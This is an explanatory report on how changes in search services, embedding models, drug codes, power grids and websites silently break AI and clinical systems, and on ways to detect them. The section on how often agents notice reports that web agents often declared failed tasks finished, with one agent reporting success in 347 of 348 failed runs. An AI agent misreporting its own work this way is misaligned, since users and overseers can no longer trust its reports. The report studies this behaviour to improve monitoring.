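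Changing the search component can change an AI's answers even if the documents stay the same. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tested AI agents on hard research questions and replaced BM25, a keyword search method, with a stronger embedding model. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4's and Opus 4's more than doubled. A supplier that made the reverse change, perhaps to save money, could presumably reduce accuracy by as much.

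*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a loss in a small model. The researchers first tested the model with a simulated search service that returned stored, highly relevant documents, then connected it to a live web search from the Chinese company Zhipu. Its scores on two research tests fell from 72.6 to 65.8 and from 39.9 to 31.7. On GPQA, a science test that depends little on searching, it scored 54.3 both times. The paper treats the two sets of results as consistent, which is fair for checking a simulation, but a deployer who changed search suppliers might consider a drop of seven or eight points a problem.

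Replacing the embedding model carries an additional risk, because vectors from two models are not comparable. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, and that the old model gives passages about antibiotics the vector (1, 0) and passages about painkillers (0, 1). The new model does the reverse, so it turns a question about antibiotics into (0, 1), and the search returns the painkiller passages as a perfect match. Real vectors are much longer, so a mismatch would scramble the results less neatly. The database will normally report an error if the two models produce vectors of different lengths, but not if the lengths are the same.

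Deployers therefore usually convert the whole collection again, which is slow and expensive for a large one. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) describes a cheaper method, in which a small program translates each new question vector so that it can be compared with the old model's vectors. This method achieved 95% to 99% of the retrieval quality of a full conversion. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that reusing the old index this way only postpones the conversion.

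### Blocked sources and closed services

Website owners can tell AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's GPTBot in August and September 2025. Crawlers that fetch pages to answer a user's question matter more for retrieval, but fewer sites blocked them. For example, 6.5% blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT-User and 6.0% blocked Perplexity's crawler.

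*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites are much more likely than misinformation sites to restrict AI crawlers. Of 13 popular misinformation sites with a robots.txt file, nine did not fully block any AI crawler. As more reputable sites restrict crawlers, a search could return as many pages as before but a less reliable selection. Neither study measured whether answers became less accurate.

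A search service can also disappear. Microsoft shut down its Bing Search APIs, which many applications used to search the web, on 11 August 2025. It had announced the closure on 12 May, giving customers three months' notice (PPC Land, 2025). A banner in the product warned that "existing resources will be disabled" (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable, *Bing Search APIs To Retire August 11, 2025*). Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* mentions reports that bigger customers such as DuckDuckGo would be unaffected.

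Microsoft announced the closure of its search API before the service stopped, but applications that relied on it could still have failed silently afterwards. An application might have caught the failed search and let its language model answer from memory, or a customer might have moved to a service that ranked pages differently. These are possible consequences, not reported cases. Microsoft recommended Grounding with Bing Search, which supplies web data to AI agents on its Azure cloud while they write their answers. Because this is a different product from an API that returns search results, customers who switched had good reason to retest their applications.

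### Google Flu Trends

Programs use vectors and search rankings as stand-ins for things they can't measure directly, such as whether a passage answers a question. The form of these stand-ins stays the same when their meaning changes, so the program keeps using them. The same thing happened in two cases from before the era of language models, one involving counts of web searches and the other a drug code.

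Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. Google checked 50 million search phrases and chose 45 whose popularity had risen and fallen with the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The official figures took about two weeks to appear, while search data was available at once.

For the week of 13 January 2013, Google estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%. Google's estimates were higher than the CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

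*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) attributes the flu model's errors at least partly to changes in Google's own search service. Google said in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. If suggestions lead 1,000 sick people to make 1,500 flu-related searches instead of 1,000, the model's estimate will be 50% too high. Google ran both the search service and the flu model, so this would be a case of one team changing a signal that another team relied on.

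In *Google Disease Trends*, Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues instead blame heavy news coverage, which they believe made worried but healthy people search for flu. The system had detectors to remove sudden bursts of searches, but their designers expected bursts to last three to seven days, and in 2012–13 searches stayed high all season.

Lazer and colleagues object that the estimate was already about 65% too high at the start of 2012, before the coverage that Google blamed. They also doubt that the coverage was heavier than during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. These objections are evidence against news coverage being the only cause, but it could still have contributed to the much larger error a year later. The evidence that the search changes were a cause is mainly their timing and which searches increased. Google did not publish its list of phrases, so outsiders could not properly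 test either explanation.

*Psychological AI* argues that the model itself was at fault because Google kept making it more complex even though flu does not follow stable patterns. Google's experiments give this some support. Retraining the same model on data up to 2012 would have lowered the estimate for that January week from 10.56% to 8.21%, removing 39% of the error. A different statistical method lowered it to 5.82%. The gain from retraining suggests that the link between searches and illness had changed since the 2009 update, but it does not explain why.

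Unlike many deployed AI systems, Flu Trends received the correct answers within weeks. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) shows that these could have improved its estimates. Adjusting each estimate using the CDC's and Google's figures from the preceding weeks cut the average squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. Kandula and Shaman also argue that critics exaggerated the errors in other seasons, partly because the CDC's own early figures need later revision. Google ended the service in 2015 without giving a reason.

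### A drug code in a Boston hospital

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, can damage the thyroid. The electronic record system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston reminded doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. The reminder came from a rule written by people, not a trained model, and the rule recognised amiodarone by an internal code, 40.

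In November 2009 somebody changed the drug's code to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe how the reminders then gradually declined. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so their reminders continued. New patients got the new code, but even an updated rule would not have applied to them until they had taken the drug for a year. The change therefore had no visible effect for the first year, and then the number of reminders fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

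The fault lasted for more than three years. Adam Wright, one of the researchers, discovered it by chance in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the reminder and it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the rule the next day. The system issued 23,519 reminders during the fault. A statistical projection from the normal periods gave 33,293, so about 9,774 reminders, or 29%, were missing. The number of patients affected is smaller, because one patient can trigger the same reminder many times. The study does not report whether any patients were harmed.

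Another fault at the same hospital also came from a change in how an outside system identified drugs, but it got attention much faster because it produced extra reminders. A reminder suggested drugs such as aspirin for heart patients who were not already taking one, and it relied on an outside service to list the drugs of that type. After a server restart, the service began returning an empty list. This was a valid reply, but it made every heart patient appear untreated. The system issued 94,343 reminders in 19 days instead of the expected 24,751. Doctors complained almost immediately, but the technical teams still needed weeks to find the cause.

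Other hospitals have had similar faults. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 doctors in charge of information systems at US healthcare organisations, and 27 had seen reminders or alerts malfunction. Eighteen said that changes to codes or data fields had contributed. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and respondents could report only the faults that somebody had noticed. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases from a range of organisations, all involving the codes for how a patient takes a drug. Some produced false alerts, and others suppressed alerts that doctors should have seen.

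## What happens when the roads, networks or websites around an AI change?

A deployed AI system also depends on surroundings that nobody supplies as a product. Developers test it within a stated range of conditions. For a self-driving car, engineers call this range the operational design domain, and it may cover certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. Other organisations maintain many of these conditions. A city looks after the traffic signals, an electricity company powers them, phone companies provide mobile coverage, and governments run the positioning satellites. For an AI agent that uses websites, the conditions include the layout of every page it visits.

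### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the streets. According to Fortune (2025), a fire at a substation caused the cut, which affected 130,000 customers. Nearly a third of the city lost power, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later.

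Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then proceeds in turn. This rule mostly worked, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sends a request for a remote employee to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these confirmations early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests spiked and the staff fell behind. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

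A modest rise in requests can cause long waits. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. If requests rise from eight a minute to twelve, the backlog grows by two every minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and the next one will wait six minutes. These figures are invented, because Waymo published neither the number of requests nor the waiting times. The company had in effect assumed that only a few cars would need help at once, which is reasonable when signals fail one at a time but not when a power cut makes many fail together.

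The outage may also have made the remote help less reliable. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and warns about cars losing contact with remote staff. In its own account, Waymo blames the number of requests and does not mention mobile coverage, so it is unclear how much lost connections contributed. If they did contribute, the cars' backup for a dark traffic signal depended on the same electricity supply as the signal.

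Outside experts mostly criticised how Waymo ran the fleet. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some stopped cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote service treats each car as a separate case. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators should control how companies use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

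Police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. Waymo then paused its service, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. The next month, the public radio station KQED discussed the event with Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors. Its presenter said that the utility's old equipment and Waymo's new fleet had both made the city vulnerable.

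Afterwards, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its confirmation rules and emergency plans. The update should reduce the backlog in the next power cut, presumably because people will check fewer crossings, but Waymo did not report how this affects safety.

Other conditions have since stopped many cars at once. Dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, the company paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

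### Why everyone noticed

The San Francisco failure was easy to see because the stopped cars blocked other drivers, and photographs of them appeared in the news within days. The software could detect that something was wrong because a dark signal looks different from any working signal, and it stopped the car in uncertain cases.

A change on the road can also cause a failure while everything looks normal. Suppose a city lowers a street's speed limit from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour, a tree hides the new sign, and a car relies on a stored map with the old limit. The car drives smoothly at 50 and doesn't ask for help. Satellite positioning can fail either noticeably or silently. A receiver that loses its signals reports no position, which a program can easily detect. A receiver that picks up signals reflected off tall buildings may report a position many metres from the true one, which is harder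 to detect.

A website redesign can make an AI agent fail without triggering an error. The agent would get an error if the owner deleted a page, but a redesigned page still has text to read and buttons to click.

### Web agents on redesigned pages

A web agent receives a screenshot or text version of a page, chooses an action such as a click, and then receives the resulting page. It repeats this until it marks the task as finished or runs out of steps.

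In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs from different periods of the web, keeping the content and tasks the same. People completed 97% of the tasks. The open-weight model Qwen-3 VL 8B completed between 2.6% and 21.4%, depending on the design, when it worked from screenshots with the clickable elements marked. When it read a text outline of each page instead, its completion rate varied less, from 19.4% to 27.5%, probably because a redesign changes a page's appearance more than its underlying text.

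Training on a single design made an agent more fragile. Before training, a smaller text model, Qwen-3 4B, completed 18.8% of tasks on a modern design. After training on the oldest design, it completed 23.0% of tasks there but only 9.7% on the modern one. Training on five designs raised its success to between 30% and 32% on those five and to 29.7% on a sixth that was left out of training. This version trained on about five times as many examples, so the variety of designs may explain only part of the gain.

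Larger models also did worse on changed pages. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten artificial websites and measured the share of checkpoints that eight models passed in each task. The models averaged 53.9% on the normal sites and 45.8% after the researchers moved, rotated and resized parts of the pages. In another version, some buttons needed a double click. The average fell to 31.3% when the page explained this and to 26.2% when it did not, while computer science students passed every checkpoint. In one run, a model repeated the same action 92 times in a row. Few real sites would start requiring double clicks, but the change shows how strongly the models relied on the usual way of using a page.

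Changes that a visitor cannot see do less harm. In *SCAFFOLD* (2026), shuffling hidden labels in the page's code lowered the success rate by 2.1 percentage points for the paper's own agent and by about four points for two others. A redesign can also help an agent. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that one agent's success rate rose from 18% to 45% after the researchers revised an interface to suit agents.

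### How often agents notice

A failed task does less damage if the agent reports the failure. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* by running 519 tasks on copies of seven websites, once normally and once with a change that a competent user could work around. They checked each site's stored data to see whether the agent had really done the task.

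| | Passed on the normal site | Passed on the altered site | Runs declared finished on the altered site that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |
| People, first attempt (140 tasks) | 76.4% | 66.4% | – |

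Four of the six agents declared that they had finished nearly every run on the altered sites. An agent can declare a run finished without claiming success, but these agents usually did seem to believe they had succeeded. Yin and colleagues found 1,887 runs in which the agent stopped with a required change still missing, including some by agents that saw only screenshots. In 1,454 of these runs, the agent's final reasoning contained a word such as "saved" or "submitted". In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a false success message and stopped without checking the order's status.

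These figures overstate the effect of redesigns. The alterations included phishing emails, network faults and false success messages as well as page changes, and some failed runs would have failed on the normal site too. The alterations most like a redesign hid or blocked the usual way of doing something. They lowered the six agents' pass rates by 2.7 to 13.5 points, although the agents had scored poorly on those tasks even before the change.

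In Bai and colleagues' tests, the models also claimed far more successes than they achieved, up to 5.3 times as many when the rules for clicking had changed. Agents that reuse notes from earlier tasks may be especially vulnerable. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which such agents lost 11 to 14 points when a web interface changed. In their own tests, which changed tools instead of web pages, the agent reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs, even though complete documentation was available.

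A newer model can notice a change in one task and miss one in another. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) changed a record after the agent had read it but before it acted, and kept the page layout the same. In a clinic-booking task, the location of an appointment changed. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 runs without help, in two of 16 when a message reminded it to check the original page, and in 15 of 16 when the final screen displayed the new location. In an insurance task, the same model checked the policy again without a reminder and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right, and nine of ten when the current policy appeared again before approval. The samples are small, but in both tasks displaying the current value helped a model that had not checked for itself.

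### Tests that go out of date

Developers could try to catch such failures by testing their agents regularly on live websites or APIs. But these tests also depend on outside suppliers, so a score can change even when the agent hasn't changed.

An early example is ToolBench, a 2023 test of how well models use a large collection of online APIs. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated four published ToolBench evaluations months later with the same settings, including the same dated version of ChatGPT, and all four scores were lower. Only 44.4% of the API calls they tried still succeeded. When they disabled some of the working tools, scores fell further, which suggests that missing APIs caused at least part of the decline. But ToolBench's grading, done by another language model, was also unreliable. Three runs of one method on the same day scored 46.5%, 50.5% and 55.0%.

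Guo and colleagues built a more stable version that replays stored API responses when it has them. Otherwise, it calls the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 generates a simulated response. This makes scores easier to compare over time, but a test that replays old responses cannot detect changes in the real API.

OSWorld, released in April 2024, tests whether agents can do everyday tasks on a Linux computer. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes fixing more than 300 reported problems, which took about ten people two months. Some came from changes to websites. The car-rental site Budget.com had added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, and speedtest.net had removed the option to export results, which one task required. Other problems were vague instructions or faulty grading, so the total does not show what share of tasks website changes had broken.

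The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's 361 tasks rely on live data from the internet. In one, the agent must find a cheap hotel on TripAdvisor, and the grading program checks for particular elements at exact positions in the page's code. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, an agent that finds the right hotel will still fail. The July 2025 update to OSWorld altered most of the task instructions, and XLANG Lab has since changed about another 10%. Epoch AI warns that correcting faulty tasks can make models appear to improve.

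Correct answers also go out of date. *WebFovea* (2026) reviewed 100 public tasks on live websites. In 13 of them, the stored answer did not match the site, either because the site's data had changed or because the answer used a different definition. The researchers could not reach another 16 sites from their network. The paper recommends saving a dated screenshot with each stored answer so that a tester can check whether the site has changed before blaming the agent.

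## How are such breaks noticed, and how could they be caught sooner?

Many of the breaks described so far were discovered by luck or through complaints. The missing thyroid reminders in Boston were noticed during a demonstration, and Anthropic found its server faults because users complained. Companies' records of their own outages give some idea of how common this is.

### Records of outages

The longest record comes from Google. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviewed outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, a chain of programs that prepares data, trains models and puts them to use. It found that most outages had little to do with machine learning. According to McGlohon's *Demystifying ML in Production*, 30% of the causes in that review were "inherent to ML" and 40% were "inherent to distributed systems", in which many computers work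 together. Poorly tested releases and overloaded machines were typical causes. Google ran this pipeline itself, before hosted language models were widely used, so these figures are poor evidence of how often an outside supplier's change breaks a system today.

Two newer studies cover incidents at Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, which hosts GPT models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyses three months of severe incidents in a system that runs models for customers. The table compares both with the silent failures that Wu recorded in one personal assistant.

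| | Microsoft, 2020–24 | Microsoft, April–June 2025 | Wu's assistant, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Hundreds of thousands (exact number withheld) | 156 | 22 |
| Causes | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' misuse 14.1%, operators' errors 12.7% (severe incidents only) | Software that runs the model 94, infrastructure 31, configuration 25, operations 6 | Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools 8, swallowed errors 5, wrong design assumptions 4, invented content 4, operating-system quirks 1 |
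| Share that automatic monitoring did not catch first | 38.3% | 26% | About 70% came from a person reading the output |
| Time from start to detection | Not reported | Not reported | 13 hours to 60 days |

In Microsoft's other cloud services, people rather than monitors reported only 13.7% of incidents. The AI services were less mature, which explains part of the gap. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and the AI services overall had 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in the other services. The kind of failure probably explains some of the rest. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned an invalid result, such as a very poor answer, without an error. Chen, Yan and colleagues note that users often report these incidents.

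The better detection rate in 2025 may reflect better monitoring, but that study also covers cases that are easier to detect. Its counts by web error code add up to all 156 incidents, so every incident came with an error. About five involved invalid output. Ranganathan and colleagues describe one case in which malformed speech output made the next program fail, which turned a bad answer into a visible error.

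### What the records leave out

None of these studies counts changes by outside suppliers as a separate cause. Microsoft's records also cover incidents from the supplier's side, where a faulty chip that makes a model produce gibberish is an infrastructure problem. For a bank that uses the model, the same fault is a change in an outside dependency.

Published repair times often omit the period before anyone noticed the failure. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected the public status reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. They measure repair time from when the company starts investigating. During a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, user complaints began to rise at about 17:30. OpenAI started investigating at 17:56 and declared the problem solved at 20:56, so the measured repair time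 is three hours and excludes the first 26 minutes. For a silent failure, the excluded period can last weeks. Only 33 of the 542 reports included a later account of what had gone wrong.

In *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services*, an unfinished proposal for an internet standard, Gaikwad (2026) explains that a company often can't date the first wrong output because it has deleted the necessary logs by the time it learns of the failure. Under the proposal, an incident that a company first learns of from a user has no detection time, so an average detection time would cover only failures that a monitor caught.

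In Wu's records, which include the silent period, detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair. The assistant's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks kept passing through most of the incidents. This is partly circular, because a failure that a test caught never became a silent incident. Wu also reviewed 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could have prevented none of them. The checks added afterwards would stop 13 from happening again. Sixty-seven checks had run empty code for months and passed every time. Wu now tests each new check by breaking the system on purpose to see whether the check fails. All this evidence comes from one system, whose owner and an AI assistant classified the incidents.

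*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five failures in gateways such as OpenRouter, two of them silent. In one, two requests arrived together and one overwrote the other's part of the conversation, while the gateway reported success. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they were measuring how well the model stayed in character. They also reserved a category for unannounced changes in a model's behaviour, but found no case documented well enough to include. They work for a company in this business, and five failures are too few to support their conclusion that the worst ones are silent.

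ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) reports that days with exceptionally many user complaints about four AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later. Such counts miss silent failures, because a user who receives a plausible wrong answer has no reason to complain. Underwood (2021) warns in *Nothing to Recommend It* that many incidents are "detected first in public" because model quality is hard to monitor. Incidents that nobody detects are not recorded, so the share of failures that are silent is unknown.

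### Five ways to look for a change

A deployer can look for changes in five main ways, listed here roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Method | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change notices and version logs | A supplier that announces changes or labels its versions | That something changed, and when | Unannounced changes under an old label; the effect on the AI system |
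| Checks on form | Rules for a valid record or reply | Missing fields, wrong types, impossible values | Valid values with a new meaning |
| Canary sets | Fixed inputs that pass through the dependency | Different outputs for those inputs | Changes that affect only other inputs; many intermittent faults |
| Comparison of distributions | Enough live inputs or outputs, and a baseline | Shifts in level or spread | Changes confined to rare cases; whether a shift does harm |
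| Outcome checks | Ground truth for enough cases | Loss of accuracy | Recent harm, until the outcomes are known |

### Notices, version logs and checks on form

Advance notice of a change gives the deployer time to test or postpone it, provided the notice reaches the right person. McGlohon advises teams that run models to tell the owners of their data where and when they need it, and to agree in advance whom to call when something goes wrong. The owners then know that the team uses the data and can warn it of changes.

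A version log can detect a change even if nobody reads the notices. The deployer's software stores the version label that comes with each input and raises an alert when a new one appears. In Grampian, a program that read the image headers could have raised an alert at the first image after an upgrade, before enough women had attended to show any change in the recall rate. The same method works for a hosted model whose replies include the version that produced them. A log costs very little, but it would have missed Anthropic's server faults, which left the model names unchanged. It also raises an alert for every harmless update.

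Checks on form also take little effort and run on every input, but they can miss most errors. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that need repair after an update to the software they run on. In an early round with 33 tasks, the researchers tested every repair that could be assembled from a menu of code fragments. A check that the repaired program ran and printed the right type of output accepted 80% of the wrong repairs.

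### Canary sets

A canary set works only if its inputs pass through the component that might change. Suppose the Grampian clinic had sent Mia the same 50 stored mammograms every week. The scores would have stayed the same after the scanner upgrade, because the old scanner software had processed those images. To detect the change, the clinic would have had to run the new software on raw images, which clinics rarely keep, or scan a physical test object each week. A change in the object's score would have shown that the images had changed, but not how many more women Mia would recall.

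Hosted models are much easier to test this way because the deployer can send the same prompts at any time. The cheapest test described earlier cost less than a dollar a year.

The choice of test inputs matters as much as their number. If a change affects 1% of inputs, a test set needs about 300 randomly chosen inputs (ln(0.05) / ln(0.99)) to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. Someone who knows what has changed may need only one input, chosen to test that change.

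### One test input from the release notes

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this idea on 60 documented changes in three widely used pieces of software: CPython (the standard version of Python), Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and the database SQLite. One change made Python's sum function more accurate. Adding 0.1 ten times used to give 0.9999999999999999 and now gives 1.0, so a new total may not match an older one stored in a ledger. Adding 2.5 and 1.5 gives 4.0 in both versions, so a test that uses only such amounts will not detect the change.

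The researchers wrote 73 tasks around these changes. In each, a program had to keep meeting its original requirements after the update, and the researchers used a hidden set of inputs to check whether a repair was correct. They compared two tests that a company might run before releasing a repair. One used typical inputs, and the other added a single edge input, which the researchers wrote from the release note to test the documented change.

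| Wrong repairs tested | Released after typical inputs only | Released after adding one edge input |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong repairs from the first menu (52 tasks) | 41.0% | 6.5% |
| Of these, repairs for changes that raise no error (23 tasks) | 57.1% | 8.0% |
| All wrong repairs from a larger menu | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Hard wrong repairs, chosen because they match the old output on typical inputs | 99.0% | 16.8% |
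| Programs written freely by gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Programs written freely by Qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| Programs written freely by GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

With the first menu, both tests blocked only 1.0% of correct repairs, so the edge input added no false alarms. The larger menu shows that the percentages depend on which wrong repairs are included, but the edge input removed most of the errors in every menu.

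A single input did not catch all the hard wrong repairs. Of the 297, 31 passed, all in seven tasks. The 16.8% is an average over tasks. Many of the repairs that passed had a limit or constant close to the right one, or a condition that was slightly too general, so they were right at the one point the input tested but wrong at others in the range that changed. Only ten of the 297 still passed when the researchers added up to three inputs written by GPT-5.6 Luna.

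The edge input helped least with programs that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote itself. Wrong releases fell from 8.2% to 5.8% of all its attempts. This model rarely made mistakes, so these figures come from only 23 wrong programs. If stronger models make fewer but subtler errors, one edge input may catch a smaller share of them, but this sample is too small to tell.

A deployer may not need an expert to write the input. When GPT-5.6 Luna saw the release note, the requirements and a typical example but not the program, its inputs reduced wrong releases in the first menu to 7.0%. Two smaller models did worse. The test became weaker when the researchers kept only the inputs whose old outputs Luna judged still correct. 15.7% of wrong repairs then passed, because Luna had excluded many of the inputs that revealed the change.

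The method depends on a notice that describes what changed. Every change in the study had a written description, and the edge input came from that description. A radiology department told only that an upgrade includes "several enhancements" could not write such a test, and no deployer could write one for a secret change. The deployer also needs the correct answer for the new input. The researchers got it by running the old program on the old software, which is impossible if the supplier has already withdrawn the old version. They did not test web APIs, hosted models or sensors, and their results fell short of a standard for strong evidence that they had set in advance.

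### Counting flags

When nobody announces a change, the deployer can still compare recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones. The following example is illustrative, but its figures resemble those from the mammography studies.

An AI system normally flags 13% of scans, and an update triples that to 39%. If the normal flag rate is p₀, the expected number of flags in n scans is np₀, with a standard deviation of √(np₀(1 − p₀)). For 50 scans, the clinic expects 6.5 flags, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.13 × 0.87), or 2.4. After the update, it gets about 19 or 20. That is about 13 more than expected, or 5.5 standard deviations, which is far too large a difference to be chance.

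Suppose the clinic sets its alarm threshold at 14 flags in 50 scans, about three standard deviations above normal. The alarm would catch about 96% of batches after the update. Each scanner in Grampian performed about 3,700 examinations a year, so one batch takes three or four working days. With no change, about one batch in 270 would set off the alarm, so a service with five such scanners would have one or two false alarms a year. Real flag rates also vary from month to month for ordinary reasons, so the clinic would have to accept more false alarms or raise the threshold.

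Gaikwad points out that detection speed depends on the number of cases, not just on time. If a break takes 50 scans to detect, a small clinic that scans 50 women a month would need a month to detect it.

The same approach works for text, where a deployer can track the length of answers, the share of refusals or how much the answers vary to reveal changes that an accuracy score can miss. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of a system's outputs fell 6.5-fold. No standard measure in that study detected more than two of seven kinds of failure.

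### Waiting for outcomes

A flag rate cannot show whether the system still finds the cancers. To check this, the clinic has to wait until it knows which women had cancer. Suppose that a change lowers sensitivity from 90.5% to 65.7%, the values that Blum and colleagues measured on Siemens and Philips machines at a shared threshold. The number of cancers needed to detect the fall is approximately

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

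Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With these figures,

n = (1.96 × 0.293 + 0.84 × 0.475)² / 0.248² ≈ 15.4,

which rounds up to 16 cancers. At 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women, the rate in the Swiss data, the clinic must screen about 2,800 women. One scanner in Grampian would need nine months for that, and the clinic would then have to wait for the last diagnoses.

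This estimate is optimistic. The formula is rough for such small numbers, and an exact calculation gives about 18 cancers. The estimate also assumes that the clinic knows the old sensitivity precisely. If the clinic has to measure that too, it needs about 43 cancers from before the change and 43 from after.

Tracking the flag rate would reveal the same change much sooner. If a clinic switched machines and its flag rate fell from 23.5% to 5.0%, the two Swiss rates, it would see two or three flags in 50 scans instead of about 12, a drop of three standard deviations.

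Outcome checks have the advantage when a failure affects only cancers. Suppose the system stops flagging cancers but treats healthy women as before. Because cancers are rare, the overall flag rate falls only from 13.0% to about 12.5%. Detecting that drop with the same reliability takes about 33,000 scans, almost two years' work for the whole Grampian service. An outcome check would raise suspicion after three missed cancers, because a system with 90.5% sensitivity misses three in a row only about once in 1,200 times. A clinic therefore needs to monitor flag rates to catch changes that affect most images quickly, and outcomes to catch those that affect only rare but important cases.

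When correct answers take months to arrive, a person can catch failures earlier by reading a sample of outputs. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's messages as a user would, with no programming allowed, and kept finding more silent failures this way than the automatic checks did. An AI reviewer that criticised the previous day's output also found real faults, including an invented claim, but it also made mistakes and once reported that a complete message had been cut off. Reading samples works better for text than for numbers, because a person can spot an odd digest far more easily than a risk score of 0.12 that should have been 0.31.

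### False alarms and harmless shifts

Monitoring also produces false alarms. In Chen, Yan and colleagues' data, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. People's reports about the AI services were false 6.6% of the time. The number of false alarms grows with the number of measurements. A hospital that checks 20 figures every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, can expect one a day. If it reacts only to differences of more than three standard deviations, it can expect about 20 a year, but it will miss more small changes.

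Running tests often costs little compared with the time people spend on alarms and on finding correct answers. Automatic monitoring can also save some of that time. At Microsoft, 90.7% of the incidents reported by monitors went to the right team at the first attempt, and engineers resolved them faster than incidents reported by people. Monitoring may not be the reason for the faster repairs, since monitors may catch the simpler faults.

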